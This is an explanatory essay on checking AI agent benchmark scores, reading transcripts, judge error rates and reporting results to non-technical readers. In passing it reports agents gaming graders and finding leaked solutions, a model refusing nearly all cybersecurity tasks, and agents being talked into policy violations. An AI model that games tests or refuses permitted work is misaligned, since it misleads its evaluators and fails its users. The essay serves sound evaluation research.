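They began with tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time, and with tasks that stronger agents failed relatively more often. From these they developed a rubric for deciding whether the agent or the benchmark was to blame for a failed attempt. The benchmark is to blame if the agent followed the airline's policy and reasonably met the customer's request, and a fault in the task best explains the failure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. They judged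 25 of the 50 tasks faulty:

- Nine have a reference solution that contradicts the policy, for example by cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify for cancellation.
- Eight give the simulated customer ambiguous instructions.
- Eight have an error in the database, a tool or the grading. In one, the tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price.

Without these tasks, the average pass^5 across the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that faulty tasks had hidden about half of the agents' capability.

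The doubling is weaker evidence than it sounds. Since 25 of the 50 tasks were removed, those tasks must have averaged 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks on which agents score close to zero roughly doubles the average, whether the tasks are faulty or just hard. If the agents had scored exactly zero on them, the average would have risen to 41.6%. The search started with tasks that agents almost always failed, so a large rise was likely.

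The evidence that the 25 tasks are faulty has to come from the tasks themselves, and it is fairly strong. Each task has a specific defect that other people can check. A team at Amazon had also examined the benchmark, and Kirgis and colleagues discovered its work only after finishing their own. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are among the 25, whereas two random selections of that size would share about 12. Most of the 25 tasks are therefore probably faulty, though the two teams disagree about nine tasks in total.

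Agents' performance on repaired versions of these tasks is much less certain. The claim about hidden capability depends on the assumption that agents would do about as well on them as on the other 25, but a task can be both faulty and hard. Corrections can also lower scores, because some agents may have passed by matching a wrong answer. Liu's re-grading of τ²-bench's airline tasks lowered some scores, although it used a different version of the benchmark and a different measure.

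The rubric also covers only failed attempts, so the search can't find tasks that let bad attempts pass, such as those an agent can pass by doing nothing. The 40.0% may therefore be too high as a measure of skill. The safest reading is that the 13 models averaged 40.0% on the 25 tasks in which this search found no fault. Supporting the stronger claim would require repairing the faulty tasks and running the agents on them again.

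#### Customers who push back

The second question was whether a good score means an agent could handle real customers, some of whom will argue for refunds they aren't entitled to. In 13 of the 25 tasks that passed the check, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. A model judge looked for attempts in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The rubric excludes violations that happened without pressure from the customer, since those are ordinary mistakes.

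Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into a violation roughly four times as often. The score doesn't show this difference, which would matter to an airline choosing between them. The exact ratio is uncertain because each model's rate comes from only 65 conversations (five attempts at each of 13 tasks), and the paper reports no check of the persuasion labels against people's judgements. Real customers may also be easier or harder to resist than simulated ones.

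#### Would better benchmarks be enough?

One objection is that log analysis makes up for poor benchmarks, and that the real solution is to build good ones. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory, but argue that in practice designers can't foresee every way an agent might solve a long task, and that more capable agents will find more of them.

The airline study supports a simpler reply, that people learn how to improve a benchmark by reading its logs. CAISI reports a similar experience in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. A review of old transcripts showed that some of its instructions were missing rules and others forbade reasonable behaviour. CAISI rewrote the instructions and decided to run its coding evaluations without internet access. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms when models reviewed the transcripts. A better benchmark makes log analysis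 easier, but new models still need checking because they may behave in ways that earlier ones didn't.

### Reviews of larger collections

UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its private cybersecurity tests, covering ten attempts by each of nine models at each of 71 tasks. In each task, the agent must find and submit a hidden piece of text. The headline result was that the newest models solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024.

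The transcripts showed that one model, which UK AISI calls B4, often did not try to solve the tasks. About 30% of its transcripts had around 800 messages each, and 95% of B4's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." B4 typically put the apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These attempts counted as failures in the score, although they don't show whether B4 could have solved the tasks.

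Other models gave up more gradually. They stopped using their tools and wrote long messages that summarised their progress, asked for help or declared the task impossible. Two models from the other developer barely used their reasoning mode, even though UK AISI had set it to "high". Written reasoning is limited evidence even when a model produces plenty of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, warns that written reasoning can leave misbehaviour unmentioned and that changes in training could make it less informative.

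UK AISI did not work out how much these problems lowered the scores, which would have required fixing the refusals and tool problems and rerunning the attempts. Its review is therefore good evidence that the score for B4 was not a fair measure of skill, but it can't provide a corrected score.

HAL tested models on TAU-bench with a "few-shot" scaffold from the benchmark's official code. The scaffold shows the agent some worked examples before it starts, and HAL's automated analysis found that the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself. HAL had to exclude all of these runs, which had cost about $1,000. The accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the leak, because a high score would have looked like the work of a good agent.

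The leaked examples made the scores meaningless, but the transcripts still showed how the agents behaved. Some agents charged the wrong credit card. One booked business class for a customer who had asked for the cheapest economy flight.

CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who published the results in December 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what an evaluator wants a task to measure and how the task works. They distinguish "solution contamination", where the model gets access to information that reveals the solution, from "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended work.

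| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Logs in which it led to success (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (software vulnerabilities) | grader gaming | 4.8% |

On Cybench, CAISI found three cases by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by any other model. This fits the idea that newer, more capable agents find more shortcuts, but four cases are too few to establish it. Rates below 1% hardly affect a score, but a rate of 4.8% could reverse the order of two close competitors if one of them produced most of the cases.

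#### If the agent succeeds, does the method matter?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent succeeds matters because a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere. An agent that succeeded because the answer was online may fail on a new problem whose answer isn't. This is their reply to people who would object that reaching the goal by an unexpected route is also a capability, and that evaluators have no business dictating an agent's methods.

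The objection is strongest when the grader checks everything the user cares about. If a program does its job and is easy to maintain, few users will mind how the agent wrote it. But graders rarely check that much. An airline's final database doesn't show whether the agent asked the customer before changing a flight, which is part of the outcome for the customer. On CVE-Bench, the agents that gamed the grader produced the specified effect without exploiting the vulnerability in question. These attempts could count as successes for someone who only wants to know whether an agent can cause that effect, but not for someone who wants to know whether it can exploit a given vulnerability.

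### How many transcripts to read

UK AISI's readers started with a selection of failed attempts from ten tasks. The team later wrote that a better protocol would include a sampling procedure that puts statistical bounds on how common a problem is. The calculation is short. If a problem affects a share p of the transcripts, a person who reads n random ones has a probability of (1 − p)^n of seeing no affected transcript. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

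p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random transcripts read, none with the problem | 95% upper bound on its rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An engineer who reads five transcripts and finds nothing wrong can rule out, with 95% confidence, only problems that affect nearly half the attempts or more. For larger samples with no problem found, the upper bound on the share of attempts affected is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of transcripts read, so 60 transcripts give a bound of about 5%. If one of the 60 does show the problem, the bound rises to about 8%.

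The formula also shows why CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating. At Cybench's cheating rate of 0.3%, a reader would need about 1,000 random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, compared with about 61 at CVE-Bench's rate of 4.8%.

The bound depends on assumptions that are easy to violate. The sample has to be random, so the bound doesn't apply to transcripts picked because they looked suspicious or were short. Readers also have to recognise the problem. If they notice only half of the real cases, 60 apparently clean transcripts give a bound of 10%, not 5%. The bound also covers only the collection the sample came from, and a different set of tasks could have far more problems.

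Sampling each model separately also helps. Refused attempts were 30% of B4's transcripts but only about 3% of all 6,390. A random sample of 60 from the whole collection would have had a 13% chance of missing all of them, compared with 3% for a sample of ten from B4 alone. Since people use benchmarks to compare models, a sensible minimum is a random sample from every model, plus a deliberate look at the strangest attempts.

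### Errors by model judges

Nobody can read 1,000 long transcripts for every rare problem, so evaluators use model judges. But judges bring errors of their own, and these matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attempts, or 2%, involve cheating. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, which is another name for recall, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly leaves 95% of the honest attempts unflagged. The expected results are:

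| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, are right. A dashboard that reported the flags as cases would show a cheating rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If the behaviour were common, with 300 real cases in 1,000, the same judge would produce 305 flags, 270 of them right, for a precision of 89%. Precision figures for common behaviour therefore don't apply to rare behaviour.

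An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total without reading every flag. The analyst subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of flagged attempts, then divides by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%. But a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the real rate is 6%, the same 67 flags imply cheating in less than 1% of attempts.

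Missed cases are even harder to measure. If people read 60 random transcripts from the 933 unflagged ones and find no cheating, the upper bound on the share of missed cases is still about 5%. Up to 45 cases could therefore remain undiscovered, more than twice as many as the judge found. HAL reported only precision because missed cases are much harder to check in long transcripts.

Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection about judges by arguing that labelling one behaviour in a finished transcript is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. A model can therefore be a poor agent but a competent judge. The published results suggest that this depends on the question:

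| What the judge looked for | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Refusals, in the guide's example | 99.0% of 400 samples |
| A broken instruction on AssistantBench | 87% of 49 flags right |
| Checking of results on CORE-Bench | all 31 flags right |
| Faulty airline tasks, GPT-5 | 66% of 35 flags right |
| Faulty airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% of 33 flags right |

Recognising a refusal is easy, but deciding whether a benchmark's answer key is wrong requires a judgement about policy, the customer's wishes and the database. Even when all 31 flags in a small sample are correct, the true precision could still be as low as 91%, by the formula above.

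Using several judges helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three models each give a confidence from 1 to 10, and a case counts if the average is at least 5. Suppose instead that at least two of the three must flag an attempt, and that each has the error rates in the example. If their errors were independent, they would flag about 27 attempts, 19 of them correctly. But language models often make the same mistakes. In the airline study, both judges flagged the same 29 tasks, and people considered at least six of them sound.

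Critics of log analysis point out that using judges to check other judges could go on forever. The practical way to stop is to have people label a held-out sample, which shows how wrong the judge tends to be, though it doesn't correct the judge's errors.

### Triage for expert readers

People's time is the scarcest resource in log analysis, especially when a transcript takes expert knowledge to understand. Triage is meant to reserve as much of that time as possible for passages where human review could change the conclusion.

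Ordinary programs can first check every transcript for its length, its errors and any limits it reached. These checks take almost no compute, and UK AISI discovered the scale of B4's refusals from transcript length. Model judges can then scan for behaviour that a program can't recognise. UK AISI got more reliable results when its judge scanned one message at a time than when it scanned whole transcripts. But some behaviour is visible only across many messages, as when an agent refuses at first and complies later, so how much of a transcript the judge reads at once has to suit the question.

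In the first round, CAISI deliberately used overzealous reviewers, because people can discard false alarms but may never learn of the cases a cautious reviewer misses. It also gave the reviewers each task's intended solution, which made them much better at telling an unusual but legitimate solution from a shortcut. Each flag listed the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person could go straight to them. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns on either side of such a passage, which is often more useful than reading the whole transcript.

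A first reader can dismiss the flags that are obviously wrong and pass the rest to an expert, starting with the cases that would do the most harm in real use and those on which the judges disagree. The expert should also see some unflagged transcripts, mixed in without labels so that the judge's verdict doesn't influence the reading. In the example with 1,000 attempts, 67 flagged passages and 60 random unflagged transcripts make 127 items to read. Reading them would establish which flags are correct, though the number of missed cases would remain uncertain. Evaluators should keep the expert's labels to test the next version of the judge.

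Critics also argue that all this costs too much, and that an evaluator with a fixed budget should spend it on more attempts or tasks instead. By UK AISI's figures, scanning 90 long transcripts for one type of statement cost about £30, or 33p each. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 per type of statement, though the real cost would probably be lower because successful attempts tend to be shorter. People's time is extra, and using a more expensive model to judge whole transcripts could cost much more.

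Whether reading the records is worth the effort depends on the kind of weakness the evaluation has. More attempts reduce random error, but they can't reveal that an answer key is wrong or that an agent never tried. With B4, more attempts would have produced more apologies. The best time to read the records is before the full run, when problems are easier to fix. HAL's leaked examples were in the instructions of every affected attempt, so someone who knew the test's tasks could have spotted them in the first transcript, before HAL spent the $1,000.

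## Writing the summary for non-technical readers

An evaluator who has checked a score and read some of the transcripts knows far more than an executive or official has time to read. The summary should give these readers the findings that affect their decisions, in words they understand, with a way to check them.

### The order of work

The writer should start with the decision the reader faces, because it determines what else belongs in the summary. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to settle what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA's advice is about planning tests on a small budget, but it also applies to summaries. A figure that wouldn't change the decision, whatever its value, can go in an appendix.

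The figures that bear on the decision come next. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, gives the example of a company that uses AI to sort job applications. The company may care most about finding every strong candidate or about filtering out weak ones, and the two aims need different measures. Readers also need something to compare a figure with. A score of 10% could be excellent or terrible, and a human score on the same test would help them tell which.

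The third step is to add the uncertainty and the main caveat in plain words. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute published by the government department ISED, gives an example. A model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. This means the model would probably score between 74% and 89% on similar questions. If a second model gets 87, there may be no statistical reason to think it is better.

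Checking whether intervals overlap isn't a proper test when both models answered the same questions, but the conclusion holds here. Even if the second model correctly answered every question the first did, plus four more, two equally good models would produce a split this uneven one time in eight.

If a result has several caveats, the one most likely to change the reader's decision should appear next to the score. For the model B4 in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, that caveat would be that the model refused about 30% of the attempts.

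The writer then says who ran the test, who paid for it and what connection they have with the developer. Finally, the writer links each figure directly to the calculation and the attempts behind it, so that a reader can check one number without searching the whole archive. The link should lead to a fixed version of the records, because a later re-grade can change the score.

### What the Canadian guidance asks for

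ISED recommends that evaluators share as much as they safely can, with at least the following:

| Topic | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Intent | why the test exists and which uses of the model it should inform |
| Method | what the test measures, how the grader works, and how far people checked automatic grading |
| Model | the version, and settings such as temperature and prompts |
| Limits | confidence intervals, likely sources of error, and whether the test still separates good models from each other |
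| Interests | the evaluator's relationship with the developer or deployer |

Some of these details change the meaning of a score. A test that asks each question once may represent an ordinary user, but someone trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model can ask in hundreds of ways. A low rate of harmful answers on that test is therefore weak evidence of how the model responds to such persistence. The date of a dataset can matter too, since the correct answers to some questions, such as "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?", change over time.

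The guidance allows evaluators to withhold only three things: dangerous content in test questions, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and enough of the test set to stop developers from training on it. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still describe how they built and validated it, and could add artificial examples.

All this is too much for a one-page summary. The table is better used as a checklist for the full report, and the writer can then pick from that report whatever could change the reader's decision. NAAIMES's guide helps less with that choice. It includes a test's purpose among the things evaluators should report, but it doesn't cover how to interpret results.

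### Two pages about the same results

Suppose that Systems A and B, the invented systems that each scored 60%, are customer service agents. An airline is considering letting one of them change bookings without a member of staff checking each change. A bad summary might look like this:

| System | Average score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | green light |
| B | 60% | green light |

Both scores are correct, but the page is still misleading. A director who read it would probably choose the cheaper system and release it to customers, even though both systems got two out of every five attempts wrong.

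Here is a better page, with invented details about the test:

| Heading | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Can System A or System B change bookings without a staff check? |
| Answer | Not yet. System A deserves a second test on the six requests it always handled correctly. System B needs a check on every change. |
| Results | System A got 6 of 10 requests right in all five attempts and the other 4 wrong every time. System B got every request right in three attempts and wrong in two. Each system succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts. |
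| Uncertainty | Ten requests are too few to predict performance on others. System A's success rate on similar requests could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. Even on its six good requests, it could still fail nearly 1 time in 10. |
| Main caveat | The test checked the final booking, but not whether the system asked the customer before changing it. |
| Who ran it | The airline's own staff, in October 2026, with simulated customers. Neither developer took part or paid. |
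| Conditions | Version 1.0 of each system, with the same tools and a limit of 30 steps. |
| Records | The grader reached a verdict on all 100 attempts. Links: System A, requests 1–6; System A, requests 7–10; System B, requests 1–10. |

The decision comes first so that the director knows what the figures are for, and the answer comes next in case the director stops reading there. This answer replaces the green light, which relied on a pass mark that the first page never mentioned. Whoever set that mark had in effect made the director's decision. The answer also includes what the airline should do with each system.

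The average now comes last among the results because it is the same for both systems and can't help readers choose between them. The counts can help with that choice, and writing "6 of 10" instead of 60% also shows readers how small the test was.

The range for System A is the earlier interval of 28% to 92%, rounded because ten tasks don't justify that much precision. The "1 time in 10" comes from the formula for transcripts with no problem found. With 30 successes and no failures, it gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate. This assumes that the six requests are about equally hard. The bound is also a little too favorable to System A, because the evaluator chose those six after seeing that System A had passed them. This is why the summary recommends a second test before anyone relies on them.

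The caveat is needed because an agent can produce the right booking and still break the airline's rules, as in the flight-change example. The row on who ran the test lets the director judge whose interests might have influenced it, and the conditions show which systems the results apply to. The line about verdicts shows that the score isn't based largely on ungraded attempts. The links go to three groups of attempts because each group supports a different claim on the page.

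### One model with two scores

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is neutral between AI companies, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the material a model has in front of it as it works.

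Scores from nominally identical evaluations often differ, by up to 20 percentage points according to IBM Research. Here the gap is 37 points. A reader who saw only the 62.7% score would think models could still improve a lot on the test, while one who saw only 99.9% would think they had almost no room left to improve. OpenAI took the second view and said that Astra "saturates" the test.

Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. NAAIMES advises evaluators to grade outputs the same way every time, but to choose how much to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. Its guide covers simpler tests than this one, but the same principle applies. A buyer comparing Astra with another company's model should use 62.7%, which ARC Prize treats as the like-for-like figure. The 99.9% score is for readers who want to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's own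 software around it.

The Next Web's headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026) overcorrects. A harness can't solve an environment without a model, so the two produced the 99.9% together. A fairer headline would be "GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a neutral harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's features." If the tester's name and the date appeared underneath, readers would know what was tested, under what conditions, and that the gap between the scores isn't progress over time.

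### Evaluation Cards

Writing a page like the airline's by hand takes time, and most published scores will never get one. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a website that produces summaries automatically for thousands of models. It belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Every Eval Ever. The site combines that repository's results with public catalogues of models and with descriptions of benchmarks that a language model has compiled from papers and other sources. (*EvalCards*, from 2025, is a separate proposal for short evaluation summaries.)

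The design is based on a review of 52 papers about evaluation practice and on interviews with people who run evaluations or use their results. The site launched publicly in June 2026.

#### From a headline to a metric

Reuel and colleagues start with the claim that GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH". This could refer to several tests, so the site gives every score a path with up to five levels:

| Level | Meaning | In this example |
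|---|---|---|
| Family | a group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | a collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | one test with its own data and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | a part of that test | advanced maths |
| Metric | the scoring rule | accuracy |

The path prevents some basic mistakes. For example, HELM's record for GPT-4o contains scores on five benchmarks and their mean, 0.634. The site shows the six numbers separately and labels the mean as a summary, so that readers don't count it as a sixth benchmark.

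However, the path doesn't include the model's settings, which can matter as much as the test. Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, with results from 84.7% to 98.9%. The highest comes from Artificial Analysis, which is also the source of the 0.994 in the example. Different settings may explain its two scores, but readers can't confirm this from the path.

In *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the EvalEval Coalition says that every number should lead back to a specific document. This is a big improvement on a bare score, but a document isn't a transcript. Most runs in Every Eval Ever come from a website built around academic papers, so readers can probably trace many scores only as far as a number in a paper. Where records of single runs exist, readers have to get them from Every Eval Ever, because the coalition doesn't yet offer them for download on the cards.

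The trail can also be wrong, because the site has to match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and different names for the same benchmark. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples by hand, the software had matched 98.3% of model names correctly but only 77.4% of benchmark names.

#### Four signals

The site attaches four signals to the scores. These are the definitions in the June paper:

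| Signal | Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else repeat the test? | flags a result if its record lacks the temperature or the limit on output length; agents need three more fields | ignores random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | share of 28 fields with an entry | a well-documented test can still be a bad test |
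| Provenance | Who reported the score, and what risks come with the benchmark? | labels the source as the developer, an independent party or a collaboration | evaluators describe their own relationship |
| Comparability | Can readers compare these scores? | flags reports on the same model and metric that differ by more than 5% of the scale | ignores differences due to chance |

The last weakness is serious for small tests. Two organisations could each run System B once in the same way, report 40% and 80%, and trigger the warning.

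The site gives no grades or pass marks. Reuel and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. They state explicitly that completeness is different from quality, but accept that they can't fully prevent the misreading.

#### The same signal in two wordings

Readers can switch between a research mode and a summary mode, which is the default. Both draw on identical records. Here is the reproducibility signal for a result without the two basic settings:

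| Mode | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Research | a warning that lists the missing fields, `temperature` and `max_tokens` |
| Summary | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." |

The second version is much easier to read, but it isn't quite right. One field controls randomness and the other limits the length of the answer, so an evaluator could publish every prompt and still get this warning. A more accurate sentence would be "The record lacks settings that someone else would need to repeat this test." It is just as plain and doesn't imply that anyone hid the prompts.

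Summary mode also reduces warnings about comparability to a short caveat, while research mode gives the size of a disagreement and the settings that differed. Summary mode describes each benchmark under three headings: what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

#### Gaps in public reporting

Reuel and colleagues also used the site to measure how well the field reports its results. Their three headline findings have different denominators:

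| Finding | Denominator |
|---|---|
| 96.5% lacked at least one basic reproducibility field | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric (48,698 had a gap) |
| the median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete | 635 benchmarks, with 28 fields each |
| 98.2% had only one reporting party | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |

The first finding shows that hardly anyone could repeat a test from these records alone. For agents, the records never included the plan or the limits of the evaluation. On 180 pairs that both developers and independent evaluators had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic fields, while the independent evaluators' records contained an average of 16.6% of them. But information missing from the database may still be public, perhaps in a paper's appendix where the software didn't find it.

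The 10.7% figure, or 3 of the 28 fields, has the same problem. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the site's source of benchmark information. Among the benchmarks on GPT-5's page, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. The median benchmark is one of the two thirds without a description, so the 10.7% largely reflects how many benchmarks the project has described so far and is weak evidence about how well the benchmarks' creators documented them.

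The third finding is that only one party reported results for 98.2% of the pairs, so nobody can compare those results with another party's. That party is often independent of the developer. By November, the homepage, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, showed 92% of score combinations as third-party. Where several parties had reported, the rate of disagreement was 7.2% as a share of all such pairs, but 51.9% as a share of groups of scores on the same metric (94 of 181). A writer could reassure or alarm readers by choosing which rate to report.

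The November homepage put the share with a reproducibility gap at 78%, lower than in June. The two percentages can't show whether reporting improved, because the EvalEval Coalition had changed the definition and the collection had grown to 134,652 combinations. The site now checks up to eight items, leaves out those that don't apply, and accepts any of several fields as evidence for an item, according to the coalition's *How the four signals are computed*. The coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* still puts the fully documented share at about 3%, which fits the old definition.

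The policymakers' guide sensibly recommends citing the date of the data with every figure and not treating a missing value as a low score. Its claim that an undisclosed detail is one "intentionally not made" goes too far, since nobody can tell from a blank field whether the developer withheld the detail or the software missed it.

#### What the interviews showed

The paper's numbers are inconsistent. The abstract gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results, while the main text gives 12 and 101,955. An appendix gives both interview counts but lists 12 people, so 12 is probably right. The two result counts differ by about 0.1%, which hardly matters.

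The interviews took place between February and April 2026. Nearly all the technical evaluators raised the problem of repeating a test. All the policy participants wanted to know who had reported a score. They also discussed the need for clear takeaways, because policy readers have little time to piece together technical details. One participant said the site was better than the other ways of reviewing results, and another called the time it saved "huge".

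This is useful evidence about what people want, but poor evidence that the cards work. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, and someone can like a page and still misread it. Reuel and colleagues planned systematic usability testing but had not yet done it.

### What experiments reveal about readers

The closest experiment concerns warnings about AI health advice. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to five groups. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four groups first read cards about the risks of language models. These cards were either general or specific to health, and came with or without an explanation of why the risks arise. Everyone then looked at the same five prepared conversations and rated how much they trusted AI for health information and how confident they felt about when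 to rely on it.

The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the health-specific ones reduced it further. The researchers had predicted that the cards would also make people more confident about when to rely on AI, but overall they didn't. Compared with the disclaimer group, people who saw the cards were more confident if they knew more about AI and less confident if they didn't enjoy analytical thinking. The experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether anyone's decisions improved. The disclaimer group also skipped the card stage, so some of the effect may come simply from spending time on risks.

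The result suggests that a caveat can make readers warier without helping them decide. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they came with advice on how to respond. This is a reason to write "System B needs a check on every change" and not just "System B is unreliable".

Simple numbers seem to help people compare models in simple cases. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people saw percentage estimates for two models and rated the better one as more trustworthy, with an effect size of about 0.7. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated accuracy influenced trust more than its stated confidence did. A headline accuracy percentage may therefore affect readers' trust more than a note about how certain the model is.

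Longer documents have their own problems. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports interviews about model cards, the standard documents that describe a model and its limits. All the participants doubted that an analyst without expertise would understand a card or know how to act on it, and found the standard card too wordy to skim. The interviews recorded opinions about other readers without testing those readers.

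None of these studies tested what decision-makers understood from a summary of an AI evaluation, so they don't show whether an executive can interpret a 95% interval, will notice that a test had only ten tasks, or will open the link to the records. The advice to use plain words and counts is sensible, but these studies don't show that it leads to better decisions.

Writers can test the summary by giving it to someone outside the team and asking which system they would use, for what, and how often they would expect it to fail. Wrong answers show what to rewrite. Even if five readers all understand the page, up to 45% of such readers could still misunderstand it, by the same formula as for transcripts.

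### How much to leave out

The case for short summaries is that busy people won't read long ones. An official with ten minutes may understand one page but could take away only the average from a 60-page report. Experts also know better than most readers which details are trivial, so including everything leaves readers to do sorting that experts would do better.

Whoever summarizes the evidence chooses what the reader sees, so a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, the developer of System B could report that it solved all ten tasks at least once, while a competitor could report that it failed each task at least once.

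Automatic summaries involve such choices too. When a model has several reported results on a benchmark, the site's Summary View shows their median, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. If these were the only two reports, the median would be about 41%, a score neither organisation reported. The two organisations may not even have tested the same model, because Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes. The Researcher View would show the range and each source's settings.

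Summary View also shows where a model ranks among its peers on each benchmark, although the coalition tells policymakers that its collection doesn't rank models. The coalition means that there is no overall ranking, but a hurried reader could easily remember "third out of 40" and forget the warning.

The best compromise is probably a short page whose main contents the evaluator fixes before seeing the results. If the template always has rows for consistency and ungraded attempts, nobody can drop one because its number is embarrassing. ISED supports templates but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming, so the page also needs space for problems nobody expected. A second person, ideally one with no stake in the outcome, should then check the draft against the full results for any omission that would change the decision.

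Links to the records discourage selective summaries because a sceptical reader can check what the writer left out. The links only work if someone follows them and has permission to open the records.

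## Deciding who may see the records

Evaluators who keep their records private often have good reasons. Kirgis and colleagues expect benchmark creators and developers to cite contamination (test material getting into training data), trade secrets and privacy. Other common objections are dangerous content and the cost of preparing files. Most of these concerns justify hiding only part of a log.

### How strong the objections are

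Contamination is the most serious objection to publishing logs from a test that people still want to use. Besides the question, a log contains a worked attempt and sometimes the grader's reference answer. Publishing it can spoil the test even for a model that finished training earlier, because a model with web access may find the log during the test. Kirgis and colleagues list web-browsing agents that opened a benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face during the test, and cybersecurity agents that found the answers in blog posts.

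The objection is much weaker when the questions are already public. Anyone can download the 50 airline tasks and their reference solutions with the benchmark's code, so hiding the transcripts protects little. The objection is stronger for UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks, which are private.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* offers the fullest reply, arguing that secrecy also makes contamination harder to prevent because developers can't remove test items from their training data if they don't know what the items are. Outsiders who suspect that a model has memorised a test also need the model's answers to investigate. Releasing the items helps careful developers, but it doesn't stop a developer who wants a higher score from training on them, and a careful developer's filter can still miss a paraphrased question. The paper concludes that the benefits outweigh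 the risks if evaluators take precautions, but concedes that nobody has yet established how well those precautions work.

As a precaution, evaluators can publish some test items and keep the rest private. Suppose a model scores 80% on the public items and 70% on the private ones. It may have memorised public answers, or the private items may be harder. Testing an older model, trained before the items were published, can help tell which. If the older model's score also drops by ten points, difficulty is the more likely cause.

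Privacy matters a great deal for logs of real conversations, but little for the airline benchmark, whose customers are simulated. Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymisation, but removing names may not be enough. A request for a wheelchair on a particular flight from a small airport could identify the passenger to anyone who was there. Agent logs can also contain passwords and the names of staff.

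Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to withhold a scaffold's private prompts or an unreleased model's written reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model. It is a poor reason to withhold the verdicts or the grading rule. But the company usually decides for itself what counts as a trade secret, and it may also have an interest in hiding an embarrassing failure.

A small part of the record may contain dangerous content, which is a strong reason not to publish that part. A transcript in which an agent breaks into widely used software could show readers how to repeat the attack. But an evaluator can remove the working attack and still publish how many attempts succeeded, how long they took and how the grader checked them.

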